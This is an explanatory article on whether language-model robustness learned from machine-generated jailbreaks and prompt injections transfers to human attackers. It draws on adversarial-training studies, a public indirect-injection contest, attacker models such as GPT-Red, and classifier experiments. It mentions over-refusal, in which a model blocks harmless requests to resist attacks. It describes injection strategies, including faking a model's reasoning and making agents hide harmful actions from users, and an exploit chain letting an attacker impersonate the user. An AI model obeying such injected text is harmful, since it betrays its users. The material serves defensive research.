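# Whether robustness learned from machine-generated attacks transfers to human attackers

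## What does it mean for robustness to transfer to human attackers?

Companies that build chatbots train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and to ignore instructions from sources with no authority over them. Some people try to defeat that training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an instruction from a source it should not obey, such as a web page or an email it reads while doing a task for someone else. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps to its rules under attacks like these. The word also applies to safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful.

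Developers look for weaknesses in their own systems by deliberately attacking them, which is called red-teaming. Paid or volunteer human red-teamers do some of this work. Other models now do much of it, and developers train their systems on the attacks those models write. But a chatbot on the open internet still has to withstand attacks from people. Whether the resistance it gained from machine-generated attacks transfers to human ones depends partly on how one measures resistance and partly on what one counts as transfer.

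### Adversarial training, and why machines write the attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail, with the correct behaviour as the target. It goes in a loop:

1. Find inputs on which the model misbehaves.
2. Decide what the model should have done with each one.
3. Train the model towards that behaviour on those inputs.
4. Attack the new version and go round again.

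*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, in which OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini, one of its small models, to prioritize the system's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and last any text that a tool returns. Each training task pairs a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, with an empty slot for a lower-priority message. An attacker model, meaning a language model prompted or trained to write inputs that make another model fail, fills the slot. It proposes a message, is told whether GPT-5-Mini's answer passed or failed, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times, a short program grades each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the passing answers more likely. The attacker model never changes, but its attacks get harder because it always works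 against the latest version of GPT-5-Mini.

Correct behaviour has to include answering harmless requests, because a model can survive every attack by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore mixed in harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Refusing or blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal, and a robustness figure means little without some check for it.

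Some developers generate one set of attacks, train on it and stop. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that training on a fixed set of attacks generalises badly, and that meaningful robustness has come only from training that keeps generating new attacks against the current model. Even then, they limit the claim to "the space of attacks used during optimization". Nobody knows in advance whether human-written attacks fall within that space, so experiments are needed to test whether robustness transfers to them.

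The loop needs new attacks at every turn, and people are slow and expensive to use for writing them. Perez, Huang and colleagues made an early case for using machines instead, for these reasons, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their attacker model wrote half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot, and 18,444 of them drew replies that a classifier marked as offensive. The human-written comparison set had 2,598 opening questions. Anthropic's researchers collected 38,961 attacks from people and released them with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), but that was a large undertaking, and the attacks targeted the models of that time. For one human test in 2026, Guo and colleagues recruited 127 people and, on top of base pay, offered a bounty for each combination of model and task type, usually $510.

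*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason: existing collections of attacks, whether from people, prompted models or live traffic, are so small that a model soon fits their particular patterns and stays vulnerable to other attacks. OpenAI used roughly as much compute on GPT-Red, its attacker model, as on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Machine attacks can therefore require a lot of compute, but their advantage is that a developer can get more of them without recruiting anybody.

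### Four kinds of machine-generated attack

Researchers use "synthetic" or "automated" for attacks that have rather little in common. There are at least four kinds.

- Small edits to text. A program swaps words or characters in an existing input. The meaning stays the same to a human reader, and the model gets it wrong. This kind grew up around classifiers, which sort text into categories.
- Optimised strings. A program searches for a run of characters that makes the model comply when it accompanies a forbidden request. The result is often gibberish. The best-known method is GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient.
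- Prompts from a prompted model. A developer tells an ordinary language model to write attacks, sometimes with the chance to see the replies and try again. The output is readable prose. The attacker in *IH-Challenge* belongs here.
- Prompts from a trained attacker. Here reinforcement learning has changed the attacker model itself, rewarding it when the target fails. GPT-Red is of this kind. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train together and each gains when the other fails.

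Even the two kinds that produce readable prose can differ a lot. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, questions from the prompted model drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. Training a defender on those questions would expose it to many successful attacks but little variety. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in early runs against a single defender, so they had GPT-Red attack many different defenders.

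Results for one kind of attack need not hold for another. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) show this in *HarmBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks against many models. They trained a model called R2D2 on GCG strings, which they kept updating during training, and compared it with Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same base without adversarial training. GCG succeeded on 69.5% of test cases against Zephyr and 5.5% against R2D2. PAIR, in which a prompted model writes and revises the attack, succeeded on 58.8% against Zephyr and 48.0% against R2D2. The training seems to have barely worked against PAIR, which a test using only GCG would not have shown.

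The same experiment included jailbreak templates that people had written and posted online. Their success rate fell from 66.0% on Zephyr to 13.6% on R2D2. This drop is weaker evidence of transfer to human attackers than its size suggests, because the success rate of plain forbidden requests fell by almost the same amount, from about 65% to 14.2%. The templates seem to have added almost nothing on either model. Zephyr's makers had not trained it to avoid harmful output, so most of the improvement may come from the model learning to refuse harmful requests at all. Also, no one had tried to rework the templates against R2D2.

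### Training source and test source

Researchers use attacks both to train a model and to test it. The attacks at each stage can come from machines or from people, which gives four combinations.

| | Tested on machine attacks | Tested on human attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on machine attacks** | Does the training work against its own kind of attack? | Does resistance learned from machines hold against people? |
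| **Trained on human attacks** | Does resistance learned from people hold against machines? | Does the training work against its own kind of attack? |

Transfer concerns the two cases where the training and test attacks come from different sources, either machine training with a human test or human training with a machine test. The two cases where the sources match show how much robustness there was to transfer. If a model trained on machine attacks fails even against machine attacks, a poor result against human attackers can't show whether robustness transfers.

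Real models rarely fit in one row of the table. Wallace and colleagues describe common practice as training on a mixture of attacks from human red-teamers, prompted models and production traffic, so a finished product may resist people because of the human part of that mixture. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing two versions of a model that differ only in adversarial training, as Guo and colleagues did by testing GPT-5-Mini before and after their training. The table also groups all machine-generated attacks together, but resistance can fail to transfer even between two machine methods, as it did with R2D2.

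### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, tasks or target questions on which the attacker succeeds. The rate can vary greatly depending on which of the three is counted. Suppose a red-teamer makes 10 attempts at each of 20 forbidden questions, and 8 of the 200 attempts work, getting answers to 5 of the questions. The attack success rate is then 4% per attempt and 25% per question.

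When people attacked the original GPT-5-Mini for Guo and colleagues, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts. They made about 33 attempts per task on average. Published definitions of attack success differ in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues measure the share of test cases that work, whereas Wallace and colleagues, when testing how attackers use repeated queries, measure the share of instances on which at least one attack works.

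*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of attempts affects comparisons of attack success rates. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 attempts, that chance is 98%. The number 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which one method could pick the best of 392 replies per question and its rival got a single reply. The reported rates were 89% and 31%, and Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures measure different things. A program can make hundreds of attempts where a person makes a few dozen, so a machine's success rate and a human's are comparable only if the number of attempts is similar or the analysis allows for the difference.

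Someone also has to judge which replies count as successful attacks, and the judge is often another model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each actually fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. Because the judge makes different mistakes on each system, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Adversarial training can change how a model words its refusals, so a comparison of the model before and after training can have the same error.

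A test can also be static or adaptive. A static test replays a fixed set of attacks written earlier, usually against another model. Suppose a firm has 200 jailbreaks that people wrote against last year's chatbot. It tries them on the new chatbot and 4 work, an attack success rate of 2% per attack. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the defended model's replies and revises the attack. Suppose the same firm asks ten people to get the new chatbot to answer 20 forbidden questions. They read the refusals, reword their prompts, and by the end of the day have answers to 9 of the questions, a success rate of 45% per question. The second rate is higher partly because it is measured per question rather than per attack, and partly because the attackers could adapt to the chatbot's replies.

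Static tests take few resources to run and give every version of a model identical inputs, but they can greatly overstate how robust a defence is. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the originally reported attack success rates for most were near zero.

A test with human attackers can replay stored attacks or let people revise their attacks in response to the model, and it is easy to miss which kind was run. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human-written prompt injection in a dataset from a 2025 competition, after setting aside one grading error. This test was static, because the attackers had written their attacks for other models and never saw a reply from GPT-5.6. Guo and colleagues ran both kinds of test and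 consider the one that let people keep revising more realistic.

### Three standards of transfer

A claim that robustness "transfers" to human attackers can mean at least three things. The weakest is that people succeed less often than they did against the same model before adversarial training. A stricter meaning is that robustness improves as much against people as it does against machines. The third is that people now succeed rarely enough for the model's intended use, regardless of how much robustness improved.

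An invented example shows how much these differ. A company trains its email-reading assistant against an attacker model. Before and after training, it gives human red-teamers and the attacker model the same 100 tasks, with the same number of attempts at each. The company will accept human success on at most 5 of the tasks.

| Attacker | Tasks won before | Tasks won after | Fall | Share of successes removed |
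|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 60 | 42 | 18 | 30% |
| Attacker model | 80 | 4 | 76 | 95% |

The defence meets the first standard, since 42 successes is fewer than 60. It fails the second by a wide margin on either measure of the gain. It also fails the third, because the company could accept only 5 successes. The company could truthfully say that the training improved resistance to human attackers, but connecting the assistant to anyone's inbox would still be a mistake.

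The second standard depends on how we measure the gain. If training cut successful attacks by people from 20 tasks to 2, and those by the attacker model from 80 to 8, the drops would be 18 and 72 tasks, which looks like poor transfer. But both would be 90% reductions. The proportional measure seems fairer here, because people had only 20 successes to lose.

The standards also can't be ranked so that meeting one guarantees meeting all those below it. If people could break a model on 3 tasks in 100 both before and after training, the model meets the company's limit even though training didn't make it more robust to them. If training lowers the success rate of both human and machine attackers from 80 tasks in 100 to 40, the gains match, but the product is still unsafe to ship.

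How rare successful attacks must be depends on the harm from one success and on how often attackers can try. By the formula above, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. That may be tolerable if a success produces a rude reply, but probably not if it leaks a password. It is hard to establish with human testers that the rate is low enough to protect a password, because a test of ordinary size may record no successes even if a larger one would find a few.

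## How do human and machine attacks differ, and why might that matter?

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form, and writing it out shows which attacks a trained model should be able to withstand. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, take the form from earlier work by Madry and colleagues. In slightly simplified notation, the developer wants the model *h* that solves

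min over *h* of the average of [ max over *x′* in *R*(*x*) of *L*(*h*(*x′*), *y*) ]

*x* is an ordinary input and *y* is the correct response to it. *R*(*x*) is the set of inputs that an attacker could turn *x* into. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's response gets worse. In the bracketed part, the attacker finds the altered input with the highest loss. The developer then adjusts the model to minimize that loss, averaged over ordinary inputs.

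For an assistant that reads email, developers can't solve the attacker's problem exactly, because *R*(*x*) includes any text that fits in an email and no program can search all of that. They replace the maximum with the worst input that their program or attacker model finds. A low final loss then shows only that this search rarely finds inputs that cause a high loss. If developers could find the true maximum, a low loss would cover every attack in *R*(*x*), whether a person or a machine wrote it.

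People can get past such a defence by finding an attack inside *R*(*x*) that the search missed, or by using one outside *R*(*x*). The second is possible when the developer defined the set too narrowly, for example by considering only the text of an email when attackers can also put instructions in an attached image.

### A limit on how much worse people can do

Human attacks differ from machine attacks, so a model trained on machine attacks faces distribution shift, a difference between the inputs it was trained on and those it later meets. Ben-David and colleagues proved a well-known result about this in 2010. It comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with models that learn from one source of data and work on another. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives the inequality in full. With machine attacks as the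 source and human attacks as the target, it reads

error on human attacks ≤ error on machine attacks + ½ *d* + *β*

"Error" here means the share of attacks that succeed. Adversarial training lowers the error on machine attacks, and a developer can measure that error directly.

The middle term, ½ *d*, measures how much the machine attacks differ from the human attacks. Any two models that the developer could have ended up with will disagree with each other at some rate on machine attacks and at some rate on human attacks. The term is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of models. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains the divergence *d* in this way. When the gap is large, two models can respond almost identically to machine attacks but very differently to human ones, so the developer can't tell from results on machine attacks which of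 the two she has.

The last term, *β*, is the lowest combined error that any single model could reach on both sets. If no model can handle both, training on one set won't produce a model that does. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation can fail for this reason even when the divergence is zero. For chatbots, *β* becomes a constraint once both sets also include harmless requests that the model has to answer. Without those requests, a model could resist both human and machine attacks by refusing everything.

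The inequality is less reassuring here than in most of its uses. Someone who trains a spam filter on last year's email and runs it on this year's can estimate *d* from a sample of the new email. A human attacker, however, chooses the target distribution after seeing the model. The inequality still holds for whatever attacks they use, but the developer can't estimate *d* beforehand, and the attacker has an incentive to make it large.

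Tramèr and colleagues derive a related bound for future attackers. It requires that models rank in roughly the same order of robustness against the new attacks as against the training attacks or, in their informal version, that the new attacker is not "much stronger" on average. They mainly had in mind an attacker who prepares inputs on some other model and never queries the target, whereas human red-teamers query the target repeatedly.

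### An example with three families of attack

Suppose every attack on an AI assistant belongs to one of three families, A, B or C. The developer trains the assistant against an attacker model that uses only A and B, while human attackers use all three. Before training, attacks from each family succeed 40% of the time.

| Family | Share of machine attacks | Share of human attacks | Success before training | Success after training |
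|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| C | 0% | 50% | 40% | 35% |

After training, machine attacks succeed 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9% of the time. If the developer replays a stored set of human attacks, they succeed 0.2 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 19.4% of the time. She could correctly report that training cut the success rate of machine attacks by 93% and that of human attacks by about half.

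But people attacking the assistant live will notice that A and B keep failing. Once they use only C, they succeed 35% of the time, only slightly less than before. With five independent tries at a task, a person's chance of at least one success falls from 92% to 88%.

To apply the inequality to the same numbers, assume that some model could resist all three families, so *β* is zero. Half of the stored human attacks belong to C and none of the machine attacks do. Two models that differ only in how they handle C can therefore disagree on half of the human attacks and on none of the machine attacks, which makes the divergence term 50%. The bound on human success is 2.9% + 50% = 52.9%. The bound holds, since the true figure is 19.4%, but it isn't much use. When people switch entirely to C, the divergence term rises to 100% and the bound to 102.9%, which is uninformative because a success rate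 can't exceed 100% anyway.

### Why unfamiliar attacks might fail too

The 35% for family C is an assumption, and there is a decent argument that the real figure would often be much lower.

A model can learn to resist an attack by learning what such attacks look like, or by learning the rule that the attack tries to break. For an email assistant, the rule might be that text inside an email is information and never an order. A model that applied this rule consistently would ignore instructions from family C even if it had never been trained on one, because they arrive inside an email. If it had only learned to distrust phrases used in A and B, it would ignore those families but obey C. If learning the rule cut the success rate of C to 4%, replayed human attacks would succeed 3.9% of the time, and people who adapted could do no better than the 5% they get from B.

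Both models have a 2.9% error on machine attacks. The inequality also gives them the same bound, because its other two terms don't depend on which model the developer trained. The theory therefore allows for failure against human attackers but doesn't predict it. Only a test with attacks from outside the training set can distinguish the two models.

The argument from rules is probably stronger for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. An instruction's authority depends largely on its source, which the developer can label for the model. Resisting a jailbreak can require the model to judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. That depends on the answer's content and possible uses, so there are more ways for the model to misjudge a request.

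### A warning from image classifiers

The image experiments by Tramèr and colleagues are the best-known example of robustness that disappeared when the attack changed. They used Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Other researchers had trained it on a quick attack, which changes every pixel slightly in a direction calculated in a single step from the network's parameters. The training seemed to work against that attack, since the trained network's error rate was 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary network.

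Tramèr and colleagues then tried other attacks with the same limit on how much each pixel could change. When they used a different, undefended network to calculate the altered images, the trained network got 36.3% of them wrong. This was more than under the earlier attack, even though the attacker knew less about the network. Adding a small random step before the single calculated one removed most of the apparent robustness, with an error rate of 64.8%, against 80.0% for the ordinary network.

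The success rate fell partly because training had changed the network so that the quick calculation produced weaker attacks. The quick attack achieved 19% of the loss that a slower, stronger attack could reach on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained one. Images altered using the trained network also fooled other networks less often. One undefended network misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those altered using the ordinary network.

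Human attackers and most attacker models that write prose don't use gradients, so this exact failure may not occur in chatbots. But the same ambiguity exists whenever a developer trains against an attack and then uses the same attack to measure progress. If the attack then succeeds less often, the defence might be stronger or the attack might be weaker, and the developer needs to test with a different attacker to find out which.

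Their remedy was to add altered images calculated on other networks, which the network in training couldn't influence. With three such networks, the error on the worst attack transferred from networks held out of training fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the error on the quick attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. A developer who tested only the quick attack would have rejected the version that was more robust to transferred attacks.

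They also give a small example of an attack outside *R*(*x*), using a standard collection of handwritten digits. Madry and colleagues had trained a network to resist small pixel changes, and it was hard to fool with such changes alone. It also misread fewer than 5% of digits that had only been rotated by 20 degrees. But when Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit before applying the pixel attack, accuracy fell to 65%, and when they also flipped five pixels at random, it dropped below 50%.

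### What carries over between attacks on language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran similar tests on language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, which they mostly turned into classifiers, for example to separate spam from ordinary email. Their attacks add a short string of text to make the classifier give the wrong answer. Each round of adversarial training added 200 new attacks to the training pool. With GCG, the string-search method that Mazeika and colleagues used to train R2D2, five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

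This resistance carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack that also builds a string to put at the end of the input. The transfer occurred in models of every size, roughly in proportion to how well each resisted GCG. Training on a weaker attack protected models much less against a stronger one. After training on strings of random tokens, the weakest attack in the study, GCG's success rate against small models fell from more than 95% to less than 75%, and larger models improved little.

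Next, Howe and colleagues kept GCG as the attack but moved the adversarial string, which had always come at the end of the text during training. When they placed it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. When they placed it at the beginning, which a person could do without any skill, no model resisted the attack reliably, although they ran that computationally demanding test only once.

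These experiments show that robustness to a strong attack can carry over to a weaker, similar one, and that larger models cope better with modest changes in the attack. But they involve no human attackers, and GCG and BEAST are similar methods. R2D2 did poorly against PAIR, which writes readable prose, so robustness can transfer poorly when the attacks have less in common. Still, if resistance tends to pass from strong attacks to weak ones, it matters a lot whether people or machines are now the stronger attackers.

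### What people did in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes recent human attacks in detail. It reports the results of a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025, with support from AI developers and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

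The attacks were indirect prompt injections, which reach the model inside something it reads. The organisers built 41 scenarios in which a model used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In each one, the attacker controlled a single piece of outside text, such as a review or a comment in a file. The attacker knew which harmful action the model had to take. In most scenarios, the model also had to hide the action from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action and a judge model checked the reply.

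The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how vulnerable the models were to a persistent group. People found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes continued at a roughly steady rate as attempts accumulated, so people showed no sign of running out of ideas.

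The contest favoured attackers in some ways. They saw the whole conversation leading up to the attack, which a real attacker seldom would, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their separate filters. But attackers could place only one piece of text and couldn't continue the conversation after the model responded, though they could read the result and start again with a revised attack. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit on vulnerability to this one-turn form of attack.

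The $40,000 prize pool works out to less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the contest and the models. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, close to 4,800 each, while the other 414 averaged about 80, so a dataset of human attacks from such a contest largely records what a few dozen enthusiasts like to try.

Dziemian and colleagues had language models label each attempt to see how varied the attacks were, then merged the labels into 27 strategies. About half of all attempts argued that the harmful action had some legitimate justification, and these succeeded 3.5% of the time. The most successful strategy, imitating the model's private reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time but appeared in only about 5% of attempts. Most strategies succeeded between 3% and 4% of the time, and individual participants often repeated one strategy many times,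 so the ranking is not very reliable.

The twenty-seven strategies are less varied than their number suggests. *SoK* (2026), a survey that maps the possible forms of prompt injection, classes nearly all of them as construction, or ways of writing the injected text. This is partly because the contest's organisers had already fixed where the text would go and what it had to achieve, which left little to vary except the writing.

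Human attacks were sometimes as repetitive as machine ones. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly identical wording and found five groups whose attacks worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one person, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Three of the other groups also came from one person each. Whether human attackers are more varied than machines, as is often supposed, depends on how many people take part and what they are paid for.

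Pay can shape how people attack. The human contest run by Nasr and colleagues awarded $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and the seven highest scorers shared another $14,600. Contestants therefore had a reason to shorten their attacks that wouldn't apply to a criminal and didn't apply to the study's automated attacks. A human attack also counted only if the model completed both the user's task and the attacker's, which was a stricter test than the automated attacks faced.

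How well human attacks transfer also depends on the model they were developed against. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Howe and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which success transferred from hard cases to easy ones but rarely the other way. A replayed set of human attacks can therefore be weak simply because the attackers spent their time on models that were easy to beat.

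These figures describe human attacks in late 2025, and the mix a new model would face may already differ. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026 and followed it with a three-week bug bounty against agents as companies deploy them.

### Machines and people on the same scenarios

To compare people with machines, Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attack in each of the competition's scenarios with one written by a model, then tested the new attack on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it first, and much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to attack, did best of all. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios,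 compared with 13% for people. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it wasn't merely repeating solutions it had learned.

A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident of measurement, but its size under fair conditions is much less clear. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.1 repeatedly, and each query can return the full record of the defender's actions, the probabilities of the words it produced, and a judge's feedback. The contest's web page showed human attackers the model's response and, once they submitted an attack for judging, the judges' scores. GPT-5.1 also joined the contest only for its last wave and received fewer attempts than any other model. Of the 2,679 attacks in the released benchmark, 109 had originally succeeded against it. If the 13% comes from replaying that whole set, most of the human attacks in the comparison were aimed at other models, and nobody had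 the chance to adjust them for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also ran the comparison on its own copy of the contest.

The result for GPT-5.5 without access to the defender avoids some of these problems because the model couldn't search. It suggests that a general-purpose model could already write injections about as well as contest entrants. By contrast, around the time of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI reported that automated red-teamers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that didn't work.

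The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied is encouraging but weaker. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version had found against each of nine models and tried them on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker was finding weaknesses particular to each model. They also claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse even within a single scenario, but they base this on reading examples and don't measure how its variety compares with that of human attackers.

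People and machines find at least some of the same attacks. OpenAI describes imitating a model's private reasoning as a new class of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered, and it was also the most successful human strategy in the Gray Swan contest. GPT-Red seems to have carried it out far better than people did. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red's attacks of this class succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, while the human ones succeeded in 4.3% of attempts. These percentages come from different settings, since OpenAI's refers to attacks in the user's own messages and the contest's to text hidden in outside material, averaged over 13 models. Even so, they complicate the three-family example, which assumed that an attack from family A is equally dangerous whoever writes it. Where people and machines use the same families, a model trained against the better-executed version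 may well resist the human version more easily.

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it doesn't consider. They restricted GPT-Red to changing one tool response or a few unprotected files, and trained it less on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. The comparison with people covers none of these, so it can't show whether people or GPT-Red are stronger in those areas.

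OpenAI describes an attack that an attacker model limited to writing text into one slot would never generate during training, however good its writing became. Experts at CAISI, the US government institute that also supported the Gray Swan contest, found ordinary software flaws in one of OpenAI's agent products. At first they thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time, letting them impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. This is a real example of family C, and finding it took specialists who understood both software security and AI agents.

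### People who attack with machines

Outside a contest, people and machines are often likely to work together, although the comparison so far treats them as separate attackers. A person can think of an approach and have a model write fifty versions of it. Human and machine work is also hard to separate in contest figures, because a web form records the submitted text but not who or what drafted it. Some of the 464 "human" attackers may have had considerable help from a chatbot.

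We lack direct measurements of how much such help adds, but the results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red give some idea of what to expect. GPT-5.5 did far better once it could revise its drafts, and revising is tedious work that a person would gladly hand over. Wallace and colleagues also found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or general advice about strategy. A person who had noticed that family C worked could supply the idea and let the model find the best wording. The 35% success rate in the example assumed unaided attempts, so it would probably be too low for a person with this help.

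OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so outsiders don't have it. A public chatbot may refuse to write attacks, but some outsiders will have other models that don't refuse. Developers can use the same division of labour for defence: a red-teamer finds a new family, and an attacker model produces enough examples of it for training. In the three-family example, that would add C to the training set and lower the 35%. The size of the drop would again depend on whether the model learned the rule or only what the new attacks look like.

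## What happened when text classifiers trained on synthetic attacks met human ones?

The early controlled evidence comes from small text classifiers, a kind of model that predates chatbots. These models read a passage and choose a label or an answer. An attack succeeds when the model gets an input wrong that a careful human reader would get right. Because these classifiers take little computing power to train, researchers could build many versions of one classifier that differed mainly in the synthetic (machine-generated) attacks used in training, then test them all on human-written attacks.

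In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on synthetic attacks and tested it on human ones, using BERT-Large, a language model that Google released in 2018. The training made the classifier more robust to human attacks when the program writing the synthetic attacks had learned from human ones, but not when the synthetic attacks were made by swapping words.

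### Where the human attacks came from

The main test uses natural language inference, in which a model reads a short passage and a statement and decides whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the passage defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. This contradicts the statement that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, but the model under attack judged that the passage supported the statement.

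That example comes from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a collection of human attacks on this task. Each crowdworker received a passage and a target label, then tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each try and had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked that the successful statements had the intended label.

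Workers attacked BERT-Large in round 1. In rounds 2 and 3 they attacked versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model, which Nie and colleagues had trained partly on attacks from earlier rounds. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 in round 1 to 6.4 in the later rounds.

Each round's test set contains only checked statements that fooled the target model of that round. The three labels are equally common, so random guessing would score about 33%. A classifier that shares the target model's weaknesses can score lower.

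### Word swaps and imitations

Sinha and colleagues used as their baseline a BERT-Large model trained on ordinary examples and then on the 16,946 training examples from round 1. They trained further versions on synthetic attacks, using a different generator for each, and tested them on the human attacks from all three rounds. In the main experiment, the classifiers did not train on any data from rounds 2 and 3, so those rounds represented future attackers.

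Two of the generators swap words. TextFooler finds the words in a statement that most affect the classifier's decision and replaces them with near-synonyms. BERT-Attack works similarly but uses a language model to propose the replacements. Both methods keep the statement's original label, but the edit often makes that label wrong. In one case, TextFooler replaced "director" with "headmaster" in a statement about a film and kept the label saying that the passage supported the statement. A third generator, CT-GAN, is trained against a classifier, but it mostly copied phrases from the passage.

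The remaining two generators imitate human attackers. Both use T5, which is about as large and capable as BERT-Large, so that any improvement would come from the attacks and not from a more capable model's knowledge. In Direct Imitation (DI), T5 learns to produce the human attacker's statement from a round 1 passage and label. It then writes up to 100 new statements for each passage.

DI's statements often don't deserve the label they carry. Imitation + Controlled Exploration, or ICE, tries to fix this while the statement is being written:

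1. T5, already trained on the round 1 attacks, reads a passage and starts a statement.
2. A small classifier reads T5's internal activity and estimates which label the unfinished statement has.
3. The program adjusts T5 slightly to make the intended label more likely.
4. T5 chooses the next word, and the process repeats until the statement is complete.

ICE mostly recombines phrases from existing attacks. For example, it combined a human statement about population growth in Nassau County with a mention of the Crystal Mountain Resort to claim that Crystal Mountain's population had increased from 2010 to 2016.

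Sinha and colleagues also trained DI and ICE on ordinary examples instead of human attacks. This control separates the effect of imitating attackers from that of adding more generated text.

### Accuracy on three rounds of human attacks

The table gives the percentage of human attacks that each classifier labelled correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Synthetic attacks added to the baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
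|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| DI, trained on ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| ICE, trained on ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| DI, trained on human attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE, trained on human attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Training on synthetic imitations of human attacks raised accuracy in every round. With ICE, the success rate per attack fell from 67.5% to 56.6% in round 2 and from 70.6% to 60.1% in round 3, or about 15% fewer successes in each. This meets the weakest standard for transfer, but most attacks still succeeded.

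These figures should be compared with the 33% that random guessing would score. The baseline was at or below chance on rounds 2 and 3, so a classifier that lost everything it had learned and guessed at random would have appeared to improve on round 3. ICE trained on ordinary examples scored almost exactly 33% in all three rounds. The versions that imitated human attacks beat chance, but by only about 6 to 10 points on the future rounds.

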